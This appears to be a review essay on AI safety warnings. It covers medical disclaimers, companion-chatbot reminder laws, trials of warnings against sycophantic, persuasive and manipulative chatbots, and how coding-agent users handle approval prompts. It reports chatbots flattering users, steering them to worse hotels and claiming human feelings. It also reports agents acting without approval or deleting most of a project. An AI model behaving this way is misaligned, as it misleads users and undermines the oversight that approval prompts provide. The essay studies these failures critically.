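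Overconfidence also means trusting something more than it deserves. The texts were general guidance that Todkar drafted with GPT-4 and reviewed, and the study did not include deliberately false versions. A rating of 3.94 might be reasonable for sound advice. People did not trust the texts in the AI category more than the others, rating them 3.84 on average, about the same as those on finance (3.85) and below those on medicine (4.15).

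Todkar's design therefore doesn't support the claim that disclaimers create overconfidence. The evidence for that claim is written comments from people who took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. Todkar's more cautious conclusion, that disclaimers had limited power to reduce trust, also requires a comparison that the study lacks. A proper test would show people true and false texts, with and without a disclaimer, and check whether the disclaimer raised trust in the false ones. Nahar and colleagues ran nearly this test in 2024 and found that the disclaimer lowered trust in the false texts.

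### The decline of medical disclaimers

While researchers were testing disclaimers, some AI models stopped giving them. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) put 500 medical questions to models from five companies, three times each, and found disclaimers in 26.3% of answers from 2022, 12.4% from 2023, 7.5% from 2024 and 0.97% from 2025.

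The years refer to when the models came out. The researchers questioned all of them between February and April 2025 through the developer interface, so they did not record what chatbot users saw in 2022. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave a disclaimer in 81% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on drug safety and interactions. Without the mental health questions, its average would have been about 13%. Rates also varied widely among the 2024 models, from 2.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 57% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

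Sharma and colleagues also tested medical images and reported that the rate of disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images. Even if the other three 2025 models gave almost none, a simple average across the four would be about 10%.

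The definition matters most. Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. They did not count advice to see a doctor. Three later studies used other definitions, questions or ways of reaching the models:

- Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, gave four models 227 real patients' questions about undiagnosed symptoms.
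- Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, asked ten chatbots about back pain through a web browser, as an ordinary user would.
- *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) is a study of how chatbots interpret hip X-rays of patients with cerebral palsy.

| Study | What counted | Share of answers |
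|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 models | Statement that the AI is not qualified | 0.97% (text) |
| Reis and colleagues | Advice to see a professional | 97% (text) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Disclaimer or advice to consult a doctor | 83% (text), 28% (images) |
| *Potential and Pitfalls* | Statement that the AI cannot give medical advice or a diagnosis | 60% to 97%, depending on the model (images) |

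The first two results are compatible because a model can leave out "I am not a doctor" and still tell nearly everyone to see a doctor. Reis and colleagues also found that all four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent symptoms.

The X-ray study is harder to reconcile with the decline because it defined disclaimers much as Sharma and colleagues did. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a disclaimer in 97% of its answers in the X-ray study, but in the earlier study its rate for mammograms fell from 12% to zero between two versions released in 2024. Differences in question wording, model version or how the model was accessed could explain the gap. Explicit disclaimers did become rarer in one set of tests, but a person who asks a chatbot about symptoms today will probably still get some advice to see a doctor.

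### Whether to restore them

Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer that reflects how serious the problem is. They argue that people may mistake a fluent answer for one that a clinician has approved, and that this risk grows as models become more accurate and sound more authoritative. O'Donnell, in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, quotes the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who has found that people generally trust AI too much on health questions. Pataranutaporn suggests that companies may drop disclaimers to win trust and increase use. Anthropic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it trains its model Claude to acknowledge its limits when people ask medical questions.

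Some evidence suggests that medical disclaimers can change what people do. Reis and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people who heard a disclaimer from a voice assistant were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. They also cite research that found disclaimers alone had little effect, and they call the evidence inconclusive.

One objection to putting a disclaimer on every answer is that people can't use it to tell which answers are dangerous. They would probably also become habituated to it. Disclaimers that appear only sometimes may not help with this either. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, a study of ten fictional eye emergencies, how often DeepSeek R1 gave a disclaimer had almost no correlation with how often its answers were potentially harmful. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners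 of Homeopathy* argues that inconsistent or arbitrary disclaimers are unlikely to improve trust or health.

Caution also has drawbacks. Reis and colleagues warn that too many referrals could send people to doctors unnecessarily. People who cannot easily see a doctor may gain little from another reminder to do so.

A disclaimer might also fail to address the main problem. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2026 trial by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people used AI models to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios. The models identified relevant conditions 95% of the time on their own, but people using them did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group that used its usual resources. A reminder that the AI can be wrong would do little for people who leave out a symptom or misunderstand a correct answer.

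Pataranutaporn argues that companies free themselves of the obligation to give correct advice when they leave users to judge the answers. This criticism partly applies to disclaimers, which also leave the judging to users and which a company could treat as a substitute for fixing errors.

On balance, the case for putting "I am not a doctor" back into every answer is weak, especially where the answer already says when to seek care. The case is stronger for answers about images. Zhang and colleagues found that the chatbots averaged only 1.7 out of 4 when diagnosing from scans alone, yet gave far fewer disclaimers for images than for text. ChatGPT 5 Plus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 gave none for images. The researchers tested only five cases, which they chose for their difficulty, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But a warning that a chatbot reads scans much less reliably than it answers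 written questions would tell people something they probably don't know and show them which answers to check.

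## Experiments on warnings about flattery, manipulation and non-human status

A chatbot can flatter its users or steer them towards a product without saying anything false, so this behaviour is harder to check than a chatbot's reading of a scan, which a user can take to a radiologist. Lawmakers also worry that people will forget they are talking to a machine. Several US states now require regular reminders, and researchers have begun to test such reminders along with warnings about flattery and manipulation.

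### Laws that require reminders

The laws apply to companion chatbots, which can sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), operators must tell users, in speech or in writing, that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction, although once a day is enough, and then at least every three hours while it continues. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) gives the effective date as 5 November 2025.

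The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a chatbot's operator to tell users that it is AI only if a reasonable person would be misled into believing it was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, then repeat this and suggest a break at least every three hours. An earlier version, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, would have required reminders for every user at the start of each interaction and every three hours after that.

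These details determine how many reminders people see. A New Yorker who chats with an AI companion for 20 minutes every evening would see one notice a day, while one who chats for seven hours without stopping would see three. An adult in California whose app is obviously a chatbot might never see one.

In California, people injured by a violation of the state's AI companion law can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In New York, only the Attorney General can seek penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

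Other states have since passed similar laws. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists these intervals as of mid-2026:

| States | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | No fixed interval | Every three hours |

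The Oregon and Washington laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. The reminders for minors in Oregon's and California's laws include a prompt to take a break, but Washington's does not.

California's entry in the table may already be out of date, because Governor Gavin Newsom signed another bill, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that it limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), the bill also amends the section of the law that contains the three-hour reminder. A draft on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* page removed the rules for minors from that section and added a new chapter on companion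 chatbots after it, so the reminder may have been moved, changed or deleted.

New York's legislature has tried to change what chatbots do as well as what they disclose. The law firm Fox Rothschild describes a bill that would ban companion chatbots from flattering users under 18. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that the legislature sent the bill to Governor Kathy Hochul in June 2026. The case for such a ban is stronger if warnings about flattery do not work.

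### Three banners above a flattering chatbot

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong. Some researchers measure it by counting how often a system agrees with false claims. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) defines it as actively affirming a user's views and reasoning, and compares a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presents several perspectives.

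In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to repair the conflict than people who used a less sycophantic one. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning could undo these effects.

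They recruited people who had experienced one of four kinds of dispute, such as excluding someone or getting involved in somebody else's business. Each participant discussed the real conflict with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. The conversation ended after the participant had sent eight messages. The final sample was 2,610 people, in four randomly assigned groups:

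- The control group saw no banner.
- The second group saw a plain notice above the chat: "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The third group's banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The fourth group saw the same warning and a further sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The banner stayed on the screen throughout. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and how much they had been in the right. They also rated their intent to repair the conflict, with statements such as "I should apologize for what happened." The table gives each banner's effect relative to no banner as Cohen's *d*, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper reports them.

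| | Plain AI notice | Sycophancy warning | Sycophancy and harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust (seeing the chatbot as honest and ethical) | Under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
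| Intent to repair the conflict | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The plain notice had no statistically significant effect on any outcome measured. Both sycophancy warnings significantly lowered trust, perceived objectivity and the wish to return, though even the effects on trust were small. Neither warning significantly changed what people thought about their conflict.

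### How firm the result is

Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect smaller than 0.15 would be too small to matter, so that they could tell an ineffective warning from an inconclusive result. They would conclude that a banner made no meaningful difference only if the end of the confidence interval showing the most benefit was below 0.15.

Higher repair intent would be helpful, as would a weaker belief among people that they were right. For repair intent, the plain notice (0.14) and the warning about harm (0.09) meet the rule, but the sycophancy warning (0.17) does not. Both sycophancy warnings could have reduced people's belief that they were right by 0.19 or 0.20, so those results are inconclusive, and the plain notice is borderline at 0.15. Large effects are unlikely, but small, useful ones remain possible, so the data do not fully support the title's claim that labels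 do not shift the chatbot's influence.

The gap between the warnings' effects on perception and on influence is also less clear for some measures. The warning about harm lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11, which was significant, and people's belief that they were right by 0.09, which was not. These effects are almost the same size, but with about 650 people in each group, 0.11 is roughly the smallest effect that reaches significance. The same warning lowered moral trust by 0.16 and repair intent by 0.01, which is more convincing evidence of a gap.

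Every participant also used the sycophantic chatbot. Because no group talked to a more balanced one, the trial cannot establish how much the flattery influenced these participants, or how much of that influence a warning would have had to remove. The researchers did not follow up to see whether anyone apologized.

However, other studies have found a similar gap. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels did not stop a sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. They also cite older research suggesting that flattery from other people affects recipients' behaviour even when they recognize it as insincere.

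### Why the banners may have had little influence

One of three explanations from Ibrahim and colleagues is that sycophancy may work through feelings, while a banner affects people's conscious assessment of the chatbot. Consistent with this, neither sycophancy warning significantly changed how understood, validated and cared for people felt (*d* of 0.07 or less). But the trial did not test whether feeling understood makes people more certain that they were right.

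People may also have accepted that chatbots flatter users without applying this to themselves. Psychologists call this the third-person effect, in which people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. A general banner warns only that the chatbot "may" agree wrongly, so users can still assume that it agreed with them because they were right.

The third possibility is that a warning makes people feel they understand how the system works, a feeling that earlier research has linked to greater reliance. The data support this explanation least. A strong effect should have made people who saw the warnings surer that they were right, but if anything they became slightly less sure. At most, the effect could have cancelled out some of a warning's benefit.

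The earlier experiment on conflicts suggests another reason. In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic chatbot was significantly less likely than the other chatbot to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their perspective. A warning banner doesn't add that perspective, so someone who has argued with a sister and reads that the chatbot may be too agreeable still hasn't heard why the sister might be upset. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that chatbots include several perspectives, or ask questions that help users think before validating them. Either change would address this problem more directly than a warning.

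### Warnings about political persuasion

A brief warning worked much better against a chatbot that argued with people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with Americans. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5.

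Participants rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot for at least three exchanges, and then rated their opinion again. The chatbot argued against their original view, or for a randomly chosen side if they had started near the middle. Before the conversation, some participants read that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. In the second experiment, another group read this warning and also learned which side the chatbot would take.

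In the first experiment, people who read the warning were 1.8 points less persuaded (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.9). In the second, the general warning reduced persuasion by 3.2 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and the more specific warning reduced it by 3.5 points, which was just significant. Orchinik and Rand combined the results across topics and estimated that warnings cut the change in people's opinions by 48%.

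The evidence that the warning helped is stronger than the evidence for how much it helped. The figure of about a half depends on how the researchers combined the results. Without a warning, opinions moved an average of 8.4 points towards the chatbot's side, and a second version of the combined analysis, in points, estimated the benefit of a warning at 2.1 points, a reduction of only about a quarter. The two estimates probably differ because the methods give different weight to each topic. The warning may have prevented more than a quarter of the real persuasion, though, because some of the 8.4 points may not have been persuasion at all. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody has persuaded them.

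Unlike the banners about flattery, this warning changed opinions without significantly changing trust. Trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, with an interval from a drop of 2.4 points to a rise of 0.7. But Ibrahim and colleagues asked about trust in the chatbot that participants had just used, while Orchinik and Rand asked about trust in generative AI in general. Someone could lose trust in one chatbot that took sides without becoming more suspicious of others.

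Participants may have dismissed good arguments along with misleading ones, just as a disclaimer can lower reliance on both right and wrong answers, so the stable trust ratings do not establish that people became better at judging arguments. Orchinik and Rand call for research on warnings that reduce the influence of manipulative AI while preserving the benefits of accurate AI. Participants who had just read about manipulation may also have been reluctant to admit that a chatbot had changed their minds. Such reluctance is a less convincing explanation for their choice of where to donate money in the first experiment, but that choice was only one of the five questions in the outcome measure.

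### Warnings during the conversation

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings that appear when a chatbot tries to manipulate someone. The tool shows a cartoon dog beside the chat. A separate AI model reads each exchange, and the dog barks when the model detects manipulation. The tool then names the suspected tactic and displays a question that invites the user to think again.

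The experiment had 150 participants in the United States, with 30 in each of five groups. They used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation about social media. The chatbot used a manipulative tactic in 10 of its 28 replies. The tactics, which designers call dark patterns, were flattery, bias towards a brand, claims to have human memories or feelings, unrequested topics introduced as if they followed naturally, and harmful advice. In one exchange, the chatbot warmly recommended a hotel that was more expensive and had lower ratings than the alternative. Participants could look up both hotels online.

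The control group had no help. Two groups read a briefing on the five tactics before they started, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. Two other groups saw the dog's warnings during the chat. One of these groups could dismiss the warnings and carry on, while the other had to type a response before continuing.

| | Followed the chatbot's suggestions | Flagged manipulative replies |
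|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning during the chat, dismissible | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning during the chat, response required | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warning made people significantly less likely than the control group to follow the chatbot's suggestions. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 8 to 28 percentage points, calculated from the averages and standard deviations in the paper. Half of the control group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of people who saw the dismissible warning.

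The warnings did not make people report more manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative reply. When asked afterwards how present such tactics had been, the five groups did not differ significantly. People who saw the dismissible warning averaged 3.12 out of 7, compared with 3.51 in the control group.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognizing manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes. They cite a shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four participants noticed that a chatbot was steering them, and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the steering's effect. In another experiment, people who correctly identified the steering still often chose the promoted product.

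A simpler explanation for the low rate of flagging is that people who have just dismissed an alert about a message have little reason to flag it themselves, since the tool has already done so. This could also explain why the group that had to type a response flagged almost nothing. The briefed groups, which received no alerts, flagged the most, although these differences were not statistically significant.

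People may have followed suggestions less often because the warnings made them resist manipulation, or just because the warnings made them pickier. For most tactics, the researchers counted someone as manipulated if they accepted a suggestion that came with the tactic. In the flattery exchanges, the chatbot complimented the user's taste and then made a suggestion, which people accepted 77% of the time. Many of these suggestions may have been good ideas that people would have accepted without the compliment. The hotel result is better evidence of resistance because one option was clearly worse.

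False alarms were common. In the group with dismissible warnings, the classifier caught an average of 8.7 of the 10 planned tactics but also raised 4.1 alarms on other replies. Nearly a third of its alerts (4.1 out of 12.8) were therefore on replies where the researchers had planned no manipulation. A few of these alerts may have been correct, since the chatbot could also manipulate people unprompted, but human coders found manipulation in only about 2% of the replies they checked that were meant to be neutral. People still heeded enough alerts to change their choices. The experiment lasted only 30 to 40 minutes, however, so it is unclear whether they would do so after a month of false alarms.

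People gave no answer for 54 of the 300 choices at the end of the two tasks, and the researchers counted these as suggestions not followed. If more of the missing answers came from people who saw the dismissible warning, the figures would overstate its benefit.

### Timing and specificity

Going by these trials, a warning may work when it comes at the right moment and is about a particular message. The dog met both conditions, while the banner about flattery met neither. People may have read the banner once and overlooked it by the time the chatbot sided with them.

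The trials provide only weak support for this. In the experiment with the dog, people who had read a briefing beforehand followed 60% of the suggestions, and those who saw dismissible warnings followed 54%. Based on the figures in the paper, the interval for this 6-point difference runs from about −4 to 17, so the briefing may have worked just as well. The warning about political persuasion also came before the conversation and still reduced the conversation's effect. Adding the chatbot's exact aim to that warning made almost no difference, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a benefit of a few points.

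Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-scanning research in which people were more likely to disregard a warning that interrupted them in the middle of a task than the same warning at a quieter moment. Requiring a response interrupted people more, which might explain why it did not help. But the two versions of the dog's warning did not differ significantly, so any apparent difference between them may be due to chance.

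A more likely reason for the different results is that one chatbot argued against users' views and the other agreed with them. People whose political views are under attack usually want to defend them and already know some arguments for their side, so a warning gives them a reason to use those arguments. To resist a sycophantic chatbot, users would have to argue against themselves, and a warning gives them little motive to do that. This remains a hypothesis because the two trials also used different chatbots and topics and measured different outcomes. Researchers could test it by giving people the same warning before they talk to a chatbot that either agrees or disagrees with them.

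If the hypothesis is right, warnings will be least effective against the kind of influence people enjoy most, and naming the problem more precisely would not help much. It might work better to interrupt the flattery with something the user lacks, for example by asking how the other person in an argument would describe it.

### Whether reminders could harm isolated users

Reminders that a chatbot is not human may upset people even when they don't mention flattery or manipulation. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that mandatory reminders could harm some of the people they are meant to protect. People who seek out a companion chatbot generally know it is not human, so the reminder gives them no new information. Some confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them or gossip about them. Repeatedly telling isolated people that their main source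 of comfort is not a person could make them lonelier.

The argument draws on research into why people confide in chatbots and become attached to them, not on a trial of reminders. In an earlier study with colleagues, *Too Human and Not Human Enough*, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo analysed 582 Reddit posts about mental health and the companion app Replika. Some users felt that the chatbot had needs and emotions that they had to look after. Posts like these show that attachment to a chatbot can be painful, but people who write about their mental health in a Replika forum are not typical users. The posts also support either side of the dispute, because a reminder might hurt or relieve someone who feels responsible for a chatbot's emotions.

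Experiments on AI labels provide some indirect evidence. Yin, Jia and Wakslak, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, found that AI can help people feel heard, but that labelling it as AI weakens this effect. In the trial of banners, however, the plain notice did not measurably change how people saw the chatbot, including how understood and cared for they felt. This may be because everyone in that trial already knew they were using a chatbot. Companion users usually know this too, so reminders may do them little good or harm.

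But the people in that trial had no existing relationship with the chatbot and sent it only eight messages about one conflict. The average result could also hide strong reactions from a few lonely participants. Three-hour reminders reach the people with the longest sessions, who may be the most attached to the chatbot. Harm is therefore most likely among attached users, whom the trial was not designed to study.

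There is still a reasonable case for reminders. People are entitled to know what they are talking to, whether or not it changes their behaviour. Even people who know that a chatbot is software can lose sight of this during a long conversation, especially if it claims otherwise. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recall that Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist it loved him and tried to undermine his marriage. When the chatbot in their own study claimed to have human memories or feelings, participants flagged the message only 14% of the time, although some may have noticed the claim and thought it harmless. A notice from outside the conversation can contradict such claims without relying on the chatbot. This matters most for children, who may be less sure what a chatbot is.

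A notice at the start of a conversation seems easier to justify than frequent reminders because it prevents outright deception and is unlikely to interrupt someone in distress. Each later reminder adds less information, and people should notice it less as they get used to it. New York's rule partly accounts for this by requiring no more than one opening notice a day, but it still requires reminders at fixed intervals in long conversations, so someone could receive one just after describing a bereavement.

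California's and Oregon's reminders also prompt users to take a break, which addresses how long people use a chatbot and could help even those who never forget that it is a machine. A study comparing users with and without these reminders could not separate the effect of the break from the effect of the words "not human". Washington's version for minors has no break prompt, but it appears every hour, so comparing the states would not separate the two effects either.

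Researchers do not seem to have tested three-hour reminders in a randomized trial with regular users of companion apps. California's SB 243 will not fill this gap by itself, because from July 2027 it requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they have made but does not require any figures on the reminders.

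## Field evidence on repeated approval prompts in AI agents

Software developers using AI agents can get permission requests far more often than users of companion chatbots see New York's three-hour reminders. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who felt that approving each action defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Approval prompts are probably the AI safety message that people see most often, at least among software developers.

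### What the user sees and can choose

A coding agent consists of an AI model and a harness, a program that carries out the model's instructions. The model might propose editing a file or running a command in the shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. The harness checks the proposal against its rules, then runs it, blocks it or pauses for the user's approval. It returns the result to the model, which proposes the next step. A session can include hundreds of steps.

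*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval prompt from OpenAI's agent Codex. The user had asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a dense line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and then searched for the result. One option was to approve the command and never be asked again about "sed -i", a command that edits files. A user who chose this to save time could also have approved later edits to quite different files.

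*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that a few products show only the question "Allow this action?" without context. Previews of changes and written plans are more informative, but products mostly use them for file edits and whole plans. Most prompts are about single commands and show only the command's text.

Users who do not want to answer every prompt can change the agent's settings. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the main choices in its coding agent, Claude Code:

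- Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.
- Accept-edits mode lets the agent change and delete files in the project folder without asking.
- Plan mode asks the user to approve a plan before the agent changes any code.
- Auto mode leaves most decisions to a second AI model.
- Bypass mode removes nearly all prompts.

The default mode matters because many people never change it. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans, and later did the same for other plans. Most of the evidence below therefore dates from when prompts were normal. People who still use manual mode may be unusually cautious.

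In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, which they tested in May and June 2026. The commercial agents mostly relied on frequent prompts, and the usual alternative was an AI reviewer that users could barely see or control. In the Claude chatbot, a setting called "Needs approval" did not guarantee a prompt. Claude once created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded that the action needed no approval. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could not make Claude ask every time.

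Michael and Roesner's study had no participants, and the products may have changed since. But their findings complicate research on users, because someone who sees no prompt may wrongly assume that the agent has done nothing that needs permission.

### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (spring 2026) reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. Neither article explains how the company calculated its figure, so the increase does not establish that people became less careful.

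An approval rate also cannot show whether people read the prompts. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and 10 of the requests are dangerous. One user reads every prompt and rejects the 10 dangerous requests and 20 harmless ones that would have wasted time. Another reads nothing and rejects 30 at random. Both approve 97% of the requests, but the second approves, on average, 9.7 of the 10 dangerous ones.

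Users are much more critical of plans than of single commands, and reject 39% of plans. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, also found that users often interrupt an agent just as it moves from planning to execution. Anthropic interprets the rejections as a sign that people review plans more closely than single commands. This may be true, but rejecting a plan is different from rejecting a command. In Claude Code, users reject a plan to ask for changes to it, and a plan can need changes without being dangerous.

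Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. About half of these users (or nearly all, on another reading of Anthropic's figures) had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. In addition, 62% of users had tried bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 97% approval rate excludes everything people approved in these ways.

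People also turn prompts off more as they gain experience. An Anthropic study from February 2026 found that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose steadily with use, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped checking actions in advance and started watching the agent work. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, attributes the rise in automatic approval partly to growing trust and partly to people adjusting a cautious default to their preferences. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it.

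### A test with a dangerous command

Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

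This decline looks like habituation, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command, so the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Repetition within the session cannot explain most of the failures, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early on, though they may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from their own work.

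The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and, like participants in laboratory studies of browser warnings, may have been less careful than in everyday life. Anthropic does not report how often they rejected ordinary prompts, so some of the 143 may have rejected the command for reasons unrelated to the danger. The company also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify making auto mode the default. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

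Anthropic's data from real sessions support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### Incident reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents that had misused files or could have done so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products, and 205 of them came from GitHub, a website where developers share code and report faults. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not demonstrably hurt anyone. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and checked its work.

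The researchers judged that the user's review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of the reports (36%). Automatic approval played a part in 80 and uninformative prompts in 31, so at least six reports involved both. The researchers also blamed the model in 168 reports and the harness in 218, which means that some of the 105 incidents were not caused by the user alone. For example, the model might misunderstand a task, the harness might fail to block the resulting command, and the user might have turned off the prompts that could have stopped it.

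The automatic approval category includes people who had switched prompts off altogether. Switching prompts off is evidence that people avoid them, not that they approve them without reading. Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. That is plausible, but the reports alone cannot establish it, because people also remove protections for other reasons. For example, one user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

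Incident reports cannot show how often any of this happens, because nobody knows how many sessions or prompts there were in total. People also have little reason to report a dangerous command they noticed and rejected.

Even comparisons between kinds of incident can mislead. Automatic approval contributed to 28% of the reports, and 25% of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, but the closeness of these figures doesn't show that turning off prompts adds almost no risk. The reports cover 13 products over two years, while the 25% is for one product in 2026. People may also be most willing to turn prompts off when they are working on something they wouldn't mind losing.

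### What developers say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, half of them in Sweden, and used the interviews to design a survey. Of the 115 people who completed it, 107 answered questions about permissions. They could choose more than one answer:

| Response to permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 48% |
| Skim them | 34% |
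| Approve by default | 21% |
| Have become less careful over time | 34% |
| Are more careful with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 77% |
| Are more careful with unexpected requests | 64% |

In another part of the survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with only 48% saying they read requests carefully. People may well overstate their care in both answers. The participants were also volunteers, many from the researchers' professional contacts or online communities, so they may have had stronger opinions about permissions than most developers.

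The interviews suggest several reasons for approving without reading. One person stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another said that with three hours left to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything". Others relied on an isolated environment to limit any damage. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. If an agent used past clicks to infer what a user wants, it might treat approvals given out of fatigue as preferences.

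A second survey, Wu, Wermke and colleagues' *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. The researchers had received 583 submissions but removed most as incomplete, duplicated, suspiciously fast or otherwise unreliable. Of the 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

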